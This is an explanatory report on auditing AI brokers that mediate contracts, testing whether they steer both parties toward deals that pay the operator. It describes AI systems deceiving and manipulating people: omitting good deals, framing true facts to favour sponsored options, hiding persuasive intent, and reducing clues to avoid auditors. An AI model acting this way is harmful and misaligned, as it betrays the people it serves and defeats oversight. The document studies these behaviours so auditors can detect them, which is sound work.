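Plan z is the status quo. The proposer has three rounds and offers y, then x, then w, and a majority approves each one. The group ends up with w, even though all three owners prefer z. The owners can work out that rejecting y in the first round would lead to x in the end, and two of the three like x even less than w, so those two approve y.

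A and B are better protected because each can veto any deal that would leave it worse off than no deal. A broker that serves a homeowners' club or a board might face no such limit. Ali and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a proposer has much less power if the group can reopen the question indefinitely. A proposer therefore benefits from a deadline and has a reason to invent one.

### A second search from the same information

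Since the parties can't name the missing deals, an auditor could have independent searchers look for them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a two-sided AI broker, so the procedure below is a design proposal.

The auditor takes a finished negotiation from the log and gives several searchers what the broker had, including both parties' answers and the results of its database queries, under the same limits on time and computing. The searchers could be AI models, conventional optimisation software or human negotiators. They don't see the broker's menu or the operator's fees. Each produces a menu that the broker could have shown, called a counterfactual menu.

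The auditor then checks whether each deal that appears on these menus but not on the broker's was feasible. A deal was feasible if its terms were available on that date, it broke no law or condition that either party had set, and it would have left both parties better off than no deal. If a rival delivery firm cut its prices a week later, a deal at the new price doesn't count.

The broker must also have been able to find the deal with the information and effort available to it. One way to judge this is to repeat the search. If searchers as skilled as the broker find D1 in 19 of 20 runs, an honest broker should miss it only about one time in 20, but if they find it in only one of 20 runs, its absence is very weak evidence of steering.

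In the five-deal example, suppose the searchers find D1 and D3, and both pass these checks. They also find D4 but drop it because D1 is better for both parties. The fuller menu is D1, D2, D3 and D5.

### Measuring each party's gain or loss

The auditor next needs to know what A and B would have chosen from the fuller menu. It can ask them, or use simulated parties as in a replay test. Their actual deal was D2, which gave 8 to A and 4 to B.

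| Choice from the fuller menu | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | −2 | +2 |
| D2 | 0 | 0 |
| D3 | −4 | +4 |
| D5 | +1 | −2 |

If A and B would have compromised on D1, leaving it out made B worse off by 2 and A better off by 2. But a single prediction is unreliable. If the simulated parties chose D1 in 60 runs out of 100, D2 in 30 and D3 in 10, the average change would be a gain of 1.6 for B and a loss of 1.6 for A.

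The auditor should report the two changes separately, because they add up to zero.

Economists have a standard way to express such a loss in money, called compensating variation. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) defines it as the payment that would make a person as well off after a price change as before it, and extends the idea to options that appear or disappear. If the numbers in the example are thousands of dollars, B would need $2,000 to be as well off with D2 as with D1. Bhattacharya and Martin estimate such payments from the choices of many consumers who each decide alone. A and B decide together, so an auditor couldn't simply apply their formula.

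### One omission or a pattern

It is hard to tell from a single omission whether the broker hid D1 or just missed it. An auditor can learn more by checking whether many omissions vary with the operator's fees, because honest mistakes shouldn't depend on those fees.

Suppose that over several hundred negotiations, the searchers find 400 deals that pay the operator a fee and 400 that don't, and that the two groups are equally good for the parties. The broker showed 240 of the deals with a fee (60%) and 140 of those without (35%). That gap is far too large to be chance, unless most of these deals come from a handful of negotiations, so the auditor should count negotiations as well as deals.

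Studies of human brokers have looked for this kind of pattern. In the United States, home sellers have traditionally set the commission for the buyer's agent, so buyers' agents have a reason not to mention homes with lower commissions. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts and found that homes with lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. The researchers attribute this to buyers' agents avoiding those homes, rather than to differences between sellers or less effort by the sellers' own agents.

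*Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) examined whether real estate agents steer clients away from homes that pay low commissions. There was no record of which homes each agent left out, so the paper used page views on the property website Redfin as indirect evidence. Low-commission listings got fewer views than comparable homes, as expected if agents weren't forwarding them to clients. Listings with the lowest commissions took 33% longer to sell nationwide, and in a typical local market they had a 75% higher risk of not selling at all. American regulators had suspected this kind of steering for at least 45 years without systematic evidence. An auditor with a broker's log and counterfactual menus would have far more direct evidence.

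A harder problem is that the operator may have a good reason to favour its own firm. Retirement plans offer a useful model. Many American employers let a fund company help choose the funds in their 401(k) plans, which can include the company's own. The same fund often appears in several plans, some run by its own company and some by others, so *It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2015) could compare how the two kinds of plan treated it. Among the worst-performing tenth of funds, plans dropped 25.5% a year when the fund belonged to another company, but only 13.7% when it belonged to the company running the plan. Among the best-performing tenth, the figure was about 15% either way.

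Pool and colleagues followed the weak funds that the company kept on the menu to see whether it knew something good about them that outsiders didn't. Over the next year, those funds did about 4 percentage points worse than comparable investments. Savers didn't correct for the bias by putting less money into them.

An auditor could test a broker in the same ways. The auditor could compare how often the operator's delivery firm appears on this broker's menus and on the menus of brokers with no stake in the firm. If the operator says its firm is more reliable, the auditor can check this by counting late deliveries. The comparison should also separate strong offers from weak ones, because an overall average can hide favouritism that protects only weak offers.

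### Adding a deal at random

An auditor could save work by using past menus instead of running new searches, comparing negotiations in which the broker showed an even split like D1 with those in which it didn't. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows why this comparison can go badly wrong.

In Wang's example, half of a city prefers a sushi restaurant called Aki and half prefers a pizzeria. A delivery app adds an expensive second sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it mainly to sushi lovers. Of the people who see it, 90% order from Aki, compared with 10% of those who don't. This gap exists because the app showed different menus to people with different tastes. The expensive restaurant had no effect on what people ordered, though the data make it look as if it made Aki more attractive.

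A broker could create a false impression like this on purpose by showing even splits only to parties who were sure to refuse them, then citing the refusals as proof that nobody wants such deals. Wang derives limits on the true effect from how often each menu appears and what people choose from it. These limits are tight in the restaurant example, where between 45% and 50% of the whole city would choose Aki from the longer menu. With other data the limits could be too wide to be useful, and the method assumes that each person chooses alone.

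Random assignment avoids the problem. In this second design proposal, also without a published test, an independent searcher finds one extra deal for every live negotiation. The broker fixes its own menu first. A random draw then adds the extra deal to the menu in, say, 10% of cases. For each side, such as buyers or sellers,

effect = average gain in cases with the extra deal − average gain in cases without it.

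Because cases get the extra deal at random, this is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of adding that searcher's deal to the broker's menus. The average must include cases where the parties ignored the extra deal, because counting only cases where they accepted it would bring back the problem in Wang's example.

The auditor can also compare how often the parties choose a deal that pays the operator, which it can read from the contracts without estimating what anyone wants. Suppose 200 of 2,000 negotiations get an extra deal. If 34% of those 200 end in a deal that pays the operator, compared with 46% of the rest, the extra deal lowers the share by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

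This estimate doesn't measure steering directly, because an honest broker that searches badly would produce a similar result. If the effect is much larger when the operator has a stake in the negotiation, that would suggest steering, though those negotiations may differ from the rest in other ways. The estimate also doesn't show what would have happened to any particular A and B.

Several problems could bias the experiment. The broker might describe the extra deal less favourably than its own, so separate software should present all the deals in the same format. Companies that negotiate often might see a new kind of deal in one case and ask for it in the next, so the random draw should assign each pair of companies to one group for the whole trial. A broker that predicts extra deals will be added might also start showing better menus to everyone, which would benefit the parties but make the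 measured effect too small.

Both parties should agree to the trial in advance, since the extra deal will sometimes cost one of them money. The searcher must keep the same secrets as the broker, and its extra deals must not reveal them.

### Huge numbers of deals and good reasons to omit them

A contract with 20 open terms and four settings for each has 4²⁰ possible versions, or about 1.1 trillion. No broker can check them all or learn what both parties think of each one. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) explains that when the terms affect one another, mediators usually search in stages, asking a few questions, looking for promising deals and then asking more. Two honest brokers could therefore ask different questions and find different deals. An auditor can fault a broker only for missing deals that similar searches regularly find, not for missing the best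 possible deal.

The searchers' information also has any gaps left by the broker's questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes, for example, how a shopping assistant could ask mostly about the feature on which a sponsored product is strongest. At least one searcher should therefore be able to ask the parties new questions. If a good deal turns up only after a new question, that suggests a problem with the broker's questions rather than its search.

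A broker can help the parties by leaving out near-duplicates, deals that are worse for everyone and deals that would expose a secret. Shorter menus can also help AI agents choose better for the parties. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, AI customers made poorer choices when they had more options, partly because they tended to accept early proposals. A fair test would therefore keep the menu the same length, for example by replacing D5 with D1, and put the deals in random order.

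If the broker must log a reason from a fixed list for each deal it rejects, the auditor can also check whether it applies those reasons evenly. For example, if the broker only rejects deals as "too similar to another deal" when they pay no fee, similarity probably isn't the real reason.

### Searchers that miss the same deals

The auditor can directly check any good deal that a searcher finds and the broker left out. But if the searchers find nothing, there may be no such deal, or the broker may be better at searching than they are. Human searchers could easily be worse than the broker, since the novice mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment suggested trade-offs much less often than the AI did. Giving searchers more time and computing power would help, provided that the auditor still uses the broker's own limits to judge whether it could have found a deal.

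The auditor can estimate how many good deals the searchers miss by testing them on constructed cases where the good deals are known. If they find 30 out of 50 deals, they probably miss a substantial share in real cases too, possibly a larger one, because constructed cases tend to be tidier.

Using several searchers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three searchers has a 20% chance of missing D1. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8% (0.2³). If they all run on the same model, that chance could stay close to 20%. If the broker runs on that model as well, the searchers may also reproduce its bias. For example, if the model learned in training to favour a well-known delivery firm, the searchers would favour it too, and the auditor would conclude that the broker's menu was normal.

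To make the searchers less likely to miss the same deals, the auditor can use models from different developers, include at least one program that isn't a language model, and replace company names with neutral labels. Models from different developers may still share biases because they were trained on much of the same text. The auditor can test for this on the constructed cases by checking whether the searchers miss the same deals more often than chance would explain.

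### Errors about what the parties want

All the measures of harm depend on knowing what each deal is worth to each party. Bergen and Kraus's AI system predicted people's preferences better than professional mediators did, but it still made errors, which matter most when the auditor compares two similar deals.

Suppose a model's estimate of B's gain from any deal is typically off by 1.5. Its estimate of the difference in B's gain between D1 and D2 is then off by about 2.1 (1.5 × √2), which is more than the true difference of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model will wrongly rank D2 above D1 for B about 17% of the time. Over 100 such cases, the typical error in the average falls to about 0.2, so the auditor can measure a pattern of losses much more reliably than a single loss.

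Averaging doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that always undervalued fast delivery would make an honest broker seem to keep steering people toward an expensive courier. The operator shouldn't supply the model, because the operator could choose one whose mistakes make its own menus look fair.

Asking A and B directly has a different problem, because they already know how the negotiation ended. A has a strong incentive to say it would never have accepted D1. The auditor could instead ask each party to rank a few invented deals before the negotiation starts, and later check whether the model's predictions match those rankings.

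## Testing the wording and what each party is told

A broker that puts every good deal on the menu can still influence which one the parties choose, because it decides which facts to look up, which of them to tell each side and how to word them. An auditor who checks only the menu, or only whether each statement is true, would miss this influence.

### Persuading with true statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one person can change another's decision using only honest reports, even if the listener reasons perfectly and knows the speaker's aim. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, minds both kinds of mistake equally, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must by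 law report whatever he finds.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with a less thorough investigation. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. He designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants, clears 40 of the innocent ones and incriminates the other 30. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she calculates

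P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

At even odds she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She decides correctly in 70 cases (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation doesn't help her.

A broker is in a similar position when it chooses what to look up. Suppose B would accept D2, the deal that pays the operator a fee, only if the operator's delivery firm is at least 50% likely to meet B's deadlines, and B initially thinks this is 30% likely. The broker could look up the firm's record on B's own route, which would settle the question, and B would accept 30% of the time. Or it could look up the firm's national record. If that record looks good for every firm that can meet B's deadlines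 and for three in seven of those that can't, B would accept 60% of the time, even though the broker reports the record truthfully.

The model assumes the judge knows how the prosecutor investigated. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue this is reasonable for American prosecutors, who must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and for drug trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance. But B may not even know that records for its route exist. A fully rational B would be suspicious of what the broker chose to report, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who isn't bound to honest reporting can't gain more from a fully rational listener than the prosecutor does. That limit doesn't apply to a party that simply trusts its broker.

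The log should show which records the broker looked up, but the auditor also has to find out which other records were available. In a replay test, the auditor could move the fee from D2 to another deal and see whether the broker then checks B's route.

### What each side knows affects who gains

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied how information affects negotiations between AI agents. In one of their games, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a single item. The researchers kept the models, rules and items the same and changed only what the agents knew. In the coarse version, each agent learned whether a price existed that would benefit both sides. In the full version, each learned exactly how far the other could go. The researchers scored each agreement by

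4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is what the item is worth to the buyer, c is what it costs the seller and p is the price. An even split of the gain scores 1, and a price that gives everything to one side scores 0.

When two copies of Grok 4.7 could exchange up to six messages, they reached agreement in 80% of coarse games and 100% of full ones. But the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 in coarse games (equivalent to roughly a 67–33 split) to 0.17 in full ones (roughly 96–4). In full games, sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. A broker that wanted to help A could therefore give both sides' agents complete information and let A's agent make the first offer.

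This wouldn't work with every model. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain almost evenly when they had full information and six messages. Telling an agent its opponent's limit doesn't reliably help that agent either, because an informed agent that moved second sometimes got less than its uninformed opponent. An auditor therefore can't tell whom a disclosure helped from the disclosure alone, and should test its effect with the models the parties use.

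The researchers also gave the exact values to a mediator that looked for the largest total gain both agents would accept. Its results were close to the best possible, while agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information. This is a point in favour of brokers that keep the parties' secrets, as long as the broker has no stake in the result. However, the games were much simpler than real contracts, and the paper's margins of error don't account for variation in a model's answers to the same case.

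### AI advisers with a product to promote

The best evidence about wording comes from studies of AI advisers that serve one person. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked one in five of the books it retrieved as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

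| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

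Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade.

The models did this partly by talking down the alternatives. They added warnings or doubts to descriptions of unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to those of sponsored ones, and gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two patterns were the strongest predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book, but the researchers didn't vary them experimentally, so they may not have caused the choices. The models rarely made up information. An auditor who looked only for exaggerated praise of the operator's deal could therefore miss much of the slant.

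Length is an easy clue to measure. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. When the model had instructions to hide what it was doing, the difference shrank to 29 words, and the gap in minimal descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Presumably, a broker trying to avoid detection could also reduce these clues but would lose some influence.

The experiment doesn't show that participants ended up with worse books. The sponsored books were a random selection, and participants in every group were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. A company choosing a supplier would have more at stake and would probably check more carefully. But anyone can look up a book, while the company might have less to check the broker's recommendation against, because only the broker has heard from both sides.

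### Labels, warnings and requests

The labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so the labels may still have helped a little. But more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

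More specific warnings seem to work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, it rose by 13.1. This isn't surprising, because nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their support rose by 6.3 points.

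*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind among 2,144 people. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when participants were told it was biased against their party.

Both experiments were about politics, so the effect sizes may not carry over to contracts. They still suggest that a broker's operator should disclose the instruction itself, such as "prefer deals that use our delivery firm", not only that it has commercial partners. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure relies on the operator's own report, so someone has to check it.

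A party can also ask for information in a form that leaves less room for slant. In Maier and colleagues' test of twelve AI travel assistants, asking for a neutral comparison table cut GPT-4o's rate of recommending the sponsored flight from 45% to zero. An operator instruction to serve only the customer lowered the rate less, to 26%.

However, the request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. A request with that rule but no table lowered the average rate for the ten openly available models to 2.4%, nearly as low as the 1.0% with the table. The rule may therefore have caused most of the reduction. B has no equally simple rule for choosing between supply contracts, so asking a broker for a table might help much less.

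Maier and colleagues also found that the size of the commission had little effect on one model's recommendations. For a customer with $50,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 78% of the time at a 1% commission and 82% at 20%. The customer's wealth had a much larger effect. At a 1% commission, the rate rose from 15% for a customer with $500 to 93% for one with $200,000. An auditor who only raised or lowered the operator's fee could wrongly conclude that the fee had no influence, so it is safer to remove the fee completely or move it to another deal. Brokers usually know how much a party can afford to lose, so the auditor should also check whether the broker pushes harder when that amount is larger.

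### Measuring slant when every fact is true

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Auditors can ask people or AI models to mark which of the broker's messages are misleading, but these judges often disagree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges who labelled persuasive conversations agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category, with agreement of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

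AI judges have a similar problem. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies from travel assistants. The models labeled 47%, 65% and 71% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, and they disagreed even more about whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) avoids some of this by comparing two texts about the same facts. In each of its 160 scenarios, a model received six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and wrote two short summaries for the person deciding. It wrote one with neutral instructions and the other as the employee of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions never told it to mislead anyone. The researchers tested 12 models or model versions and measured five changes.

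| Measure | What rises when the summary favours the goal | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of unfavourable ones | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts, minus share about unfavourable ones | 0.06 |
| Ordering | How often a favourable fact comes before an unfavourable one | 0.11 |
| Specificity | Share of the numbers left out | 0.02 |
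| Framing | How favourably the wording presents each fact, from −1 to 1 | 0.20 |

Even with a goal, the models included about 99% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts. But all 12 used wording that favoured the goal more, and 11 shifted significantly toward putting favourable facts first. A checklist of facts that a broker must mention would have caught almost none of this.

The first four measures mostly require matching and counting, which makes them easier for two auditors to reproduce than a general verdict of "misleading". Framing still requires a judge to decide, for example, which way "just $8,900" and "as much as $8,900" each slant the same figure. The scores also don't show how much a reader's decision would change, so an auditor needs a separate test for that.

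### TourMart: one trip, two descriptions

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested how a sales message affects decisions while the traveller and the trip stay the same. One AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, played an online travel agent instructed to maximise commission. It recommended a trip to each simulated traveller and wrote a message about it. Liu's software also produced a plain message that gave only the trip, its total price, the commission rate and any extras.

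A second model read each message on the traveller's behalf, without making the decision itself. It rated how well the trip seemed to fit, how trustworthy the message was, how risky the trip seemed and how urgent the decision felt, and a fixed formula turned these ratings into a yes or no. The traveller accepted if

(u − p) + clip(λ × m × b) ≥ τ × b,

where u is the value of the trip to the traveller, p is its price, b is the traveller's budget and τ is the smallest gain the traveller will accept, as a share of the budget. The message's effect is

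m = 0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency.

The weight λ sets how strongly the message counts. "Clip" limits the amount the message can add or subtract to a share κ of the budget. In the main test, λ was 1 and κ was 5%. Regardless of the message, a traveller refused any trip whose cost exceeded its value by more than 10% of the budget.

Suppose a traveller has a budget of $1,000 and wants a gain of at least $40, but the trip is worth only $20 more than it costs. The sales message produces ratings of 0.5 for fit, 0.8 for trust, 0.1 for risk and 0.2 for urgency. These ratings add $26.50 to the $20, and the traveller accepts because the total of $46.50 is above $40. The plain message scores 0.8 for trust and zero for everything else. It adds $12, and the traveller refuses because the total is $32.

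Liu used 143 pairs in which the trip was close to the traveller's threshold, so that a message could change the decision. When a larger Qwen model read the messages, travellers accepted 81 trips with the sales message and 70 with the plain one, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. The sales message turned 12 refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal (McNemar's test, p = 0.003).

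With Llama 3.1-8B as the reader, five decisions changed, all toward acceptance, for a shift of 3.50 points. Five changes in the same direction can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant. Liu then ran a larger sample of 270 pairs, in which eight decisions changed, again all toward acceptance, for a shift of 2.96 points (p = 0.008). This is useful support, but weaker than a planned test would have been, because Liu enlarged the sample after seeing the first result.

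The exact effect sizes also depend on how Liu treated repeated runs. The 143 pairs include only the last run for each combination of market, traveller and trip. Counting every run separately gives 409 pairs and different sizes.

Liu repeated the calculation with 36 combinations of λ and κ. The largest shifts were 10.49 points with the Qwen reader and 7.69 with Llama. At some high settings, the Llama travellers accepted every trip even after reading the plain message, so the sales message could not raise acceptance any further. An auditor who tested only those settings could wrongly conclude that the sales message had no influence.

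### Six checks on the message writer

A message can fail to persuade because the model that wrote it malfunctioned, so Liu applied six checks to the writing model. The table shows the results for the Qwen model that wrote the messages in the main test and for a Llama model that Liu considered as a replacement.

| Check | Required | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in a format the software can read | At least 85% | 100% | 100% |
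| Recommendation names an actual trip | At least 80% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Typical (median) message length | 10–200 words | 23 | **6** |
| Refusals and hedging | At most 20% | **55.9%** | 8.0% |
| Messages that differ from one another | At least 30% | 74.1% | **4.0%** |
| Internal codes visible to the traveller | At most 20% | 0% | **84.6%** |

The writer behind the main result failed one of the study's own checks because more than half of its output matched phrases such as "unfortunately" or "unable to find". The study therefore probably doesn't show how much a competent salesperson could achieve. The Llama model mostly repeated a few very short messages. Asking it for two sentences of 15 to 40 words fixed this, but Liu didn't rerun the steering test with that instruction.

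Liu had also loosened the limits for length and refusals after seeing earlier results, though this didn't turn any failure into a pass. Passing all six checks would mean only that the messages were usable in a test, and a fluent, subtle and misleading message would pass easily.

### What the TourMart figures leave open

Liu suggests that a company could report a result such as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions. This would be easy to misread because Liu chose cases in which the traveller was nearly undecided. If travellers were nearly undecided in only a fifth of real sessions, and messages had no effect on the rest, the overall rate would be about 1.5 per 100.

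The travellers were simulated, the models were small by 2026 standards, and Liu chose the weights in the formula without calibrating them on real customers. The test also covers only the message, so it would miss a travel agent that recommended the wrong trip. An auditor would still need to test for omitted deals.

A larger problem for auditors is the choice of comparison. The plain message was shorter than the sales message and stated the commission rate, so the difference in their effects combines sales language, extra detail and disclosure. A model told to serve the traveller might also have written something more persuasive than the plain message. To measure steering as defined for brokers, auditors need to compare messages from the same model with and without the operator's interest, as Giannouris and colleagues did with institutional goals.

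Even a plain message isn't neutral to every reader. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Qwen reader gave trips in plain messages an average fit rating of 0.01, and the Llama reader gave them 0.60. If A and B use different AI delegates, the same words from the broker could give them very different impressions.

### Neutral rewrites for both parties

Each of these tests had one customer. A two-party version could work as follows, though nobody seems to have published a test of it.

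The auditor takes a negotiation from the log and lists the facts in the broker's messages. A separate model, which isn't given any information about the operator's fees, then rewrites the messages to each party. It keeps every fact and number, gives each deal about the same space, and puts the deals in random order. It must not add anything from the other party's messages, because this would reveal that party's secrets and change both the wording and the information being tested.

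Softening individual words wouldn't be enough, because it would leave the broker's arguments in the same order. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) describes one set of instructions with this limit, which let a model replace emotional words with milder ones but not delete, add or reorder facts. The study also found that language models overestimate how well their rewrites work, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the rewriter to evaluate its own text. A better check is to give the rewriter two messages with the same facts, one slanted toward D1 and the other toward D2. If readers of the two rewrites still choose differently, some of the slant has survived.

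Next, simulated versions of A and B negotiate under every combination of original and rewritten messages. Suppose the broker shows all the deals, including D1 (the even split), and the parties choose D2 in the following shares of runs.

| | B reads the original | B reads the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the original | 60% | 42% |
| A reads the rewrite | 55% | 38% |

Rewriting only the broker's messages to B lowers the share by 18 points, while rewriting only those to A lowers it by 5, so most of the influence comes from what the broker told B. An auditor should expect this from a broker that favours D2, because A already prefers D2 to D1 and needs little persuasion. Averaging over both parties' messages would hide some of the slant. If each figure came from 200 separate negotiations, the margin of error for the 18-point difference would be about 10 points. Using the same 200 negotiations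 for all four combinations would usually reduce that margin.

The 18 points aren't yet a measure of steering, because an honest broker might also argue for D2 if it thought D2 was most likely to succeed. The auditor should therefore move the fee from D2 to D1, have the broker write new messages, and repeat the test. If the broker's messages now push B toward D1, the fee is the likely reason.

### Comparing what A and B heard

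The auditor can also compare the two sets of messages with each other. In this example, every statement is true.

| Fact | What A heard | What B heard | Does confidentiality explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's delivery firm is late 8% of the time | "Late 8% of the time" | "A solid record" | No |
| The delivery firm in D1 is new to the region | Nothing | The first point about D1 | No |
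| B could accept a gain of 2 | Nothing | B already knows | Yes |

A received a number that B didn't, and only B received a warning about D1. The auditor can score each party's messages separately on Giannouris and colleagues' five measures, then subtract one set of scores from the other. Only facts that both parties may know should count, so that a broker doesn't score badly for protecting confidential information. Someone other than the operator should decide which facts are confidential, ideally before seeing the messages.

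Even an honest broker will tell the parties different things. If B asks three questions about delivery and A asks none, B will hear more about delivery. As with omitted deals, the auditor should check across many negotiations whether the differences follow the operator's fees. For instance, the broker might regularly leave out numbers when talking to the party less keen on the deal that pays the operator.

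Qiu and Mei argue that people should be able to discount or reverse commercial influence as well as detect it. A broker could make this possible by sending each party the neutral rewrite along with its own message. B would then read "late 8% of the time" before agreeing to D2. But the rewriter can only use the facts it receives, so if the broker looked up the firm's national record instead of its record on B's route, the neutral version would contain the national record too.

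## Comparing proposals with a declared rule

An operator can declare, in advance, a rule that turns the parties' reported preferences into a deal. This rule, called a reference mechanism, determines which deal the broker should have proposed, whereas replay tests, independent searches and neutral rewrites show only how it might have behaved differently. The auditor applies the rule to the reports in the log and checks whether the broker proposed the same deal. A single departure could be an accident, but the operator should have to explain repeated ones, especially if they mostly lead to deals that pay the operator a fee.

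Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind on a two-sided AI broker, but the rules are among the oldest results in bargaining theory.

### Three rules and five deals

Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion propose, in *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (2026), an AI intermediary that takes private information from both sides of a contract and works out optimal terms. "Optimal" can mean several things. If g_A and g_B are the parties' gains over their no-deal outcomes, three common rules are:

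- Total gain: choose the deal with the highest g_A + g_B.
- Nash bargaining: choose the deal with the highest g_A × g_B, among deals that benefit both parties.
- Worst-off: choose the deal with the highest min(g_A, g_B), the smaller of the two gains.

The mathematician John Nash derived the product rule in 1950 from a few conditions, such as treating the parties alike and never choosing a deal when another would be better for both. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares all three rules for two self-interested agents choosing a joint plan. The rules give these scores in the five-deal example.

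| Deal | A gains | B gains | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| D2 (pays the operator) | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| D3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| D4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| D5 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 2 |

The Nash and worst-off rules both choose D1, so an auditor using either would object to D2. An auditor using the total-gain rule could not object to D2, because D1, D2 and D3 tie. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) measures efficiency as a deal's total gain divided by the highest total available, so D2 would score 100%. The total-gain rule is even less useful when the parties negotiate only a price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) notes that the total is then the same at every price, since the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. The Nash rule would choose the price that splits the gain equally.

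The Nash rule also gives the same answer whatever scale each party uses. If the broker doubled all of B's scores, every product would double and D1 would still win. The worst-off rule would switch to D2, because D2 would appear to give each party 8, while D1 would appear to give A 6 and B 12. The total-gain rule would switch to D3. Independence from scale matters most when gains are measured in satisfaction scores rather than dollars, because there is no obvious way to compare the two parties' satisfaction.

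But *Rational Bargaining* (2026) criticizes the Nash rule, arguing that a mediator who decides for a group should be as consistent as a rational individual, who would never prefer a coin toss between two deals to both deals. The Nash rule can score the coin toss higher than both. A coin toss between D2 and D3 gives each party 6 on average, for a product of 36, while each deal alone scores only 32. The total-gain rule avoids this inconsistency, since the coin toss also totals 12, but it can't distinguish D2 from D1.

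### Why the operator should declare the rule first

An operator that could choose its rule after the negotiation could defend almost any proposal. Economists often use a version of the Nash rule that gives the stronger bargainer more weight. If A has a weight of two, the score is g_A² × g_B, and D2 beats D1 by 256 to 216. To justify D2, the operator would only have to say that A was the stronger bargainer. Doubling B's weight instead would justify D3, and giving A a weight of six would justify D5. Only D4 cannot be defended this way, because D1 is better for both parties.

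The choice of rule determines what counts as steering in this kind of audit. The operator should publish the rule before the parties disclose anything, and give a dated fingerprint of the rule to someone the operator doesn't control. The declaration needs to include the formula and any weights, how the broker measures gains and no-deal outcomes, which deals it compares, and how it breaks ties.

The tie-breaking rule is easy to overlook. An operator that declared the total-gain rule without one could choose D2 over D1 every time without breaking its promise. If the operator promised to break ties at random, the auditor could check whether it did. In 60 negotiations, each with three tied deals, one of which pays the operator, an honest broker would choose the paying deal about 20 times. The chance that it would choose that deal 35 or more times is less than 1 in 10,000.

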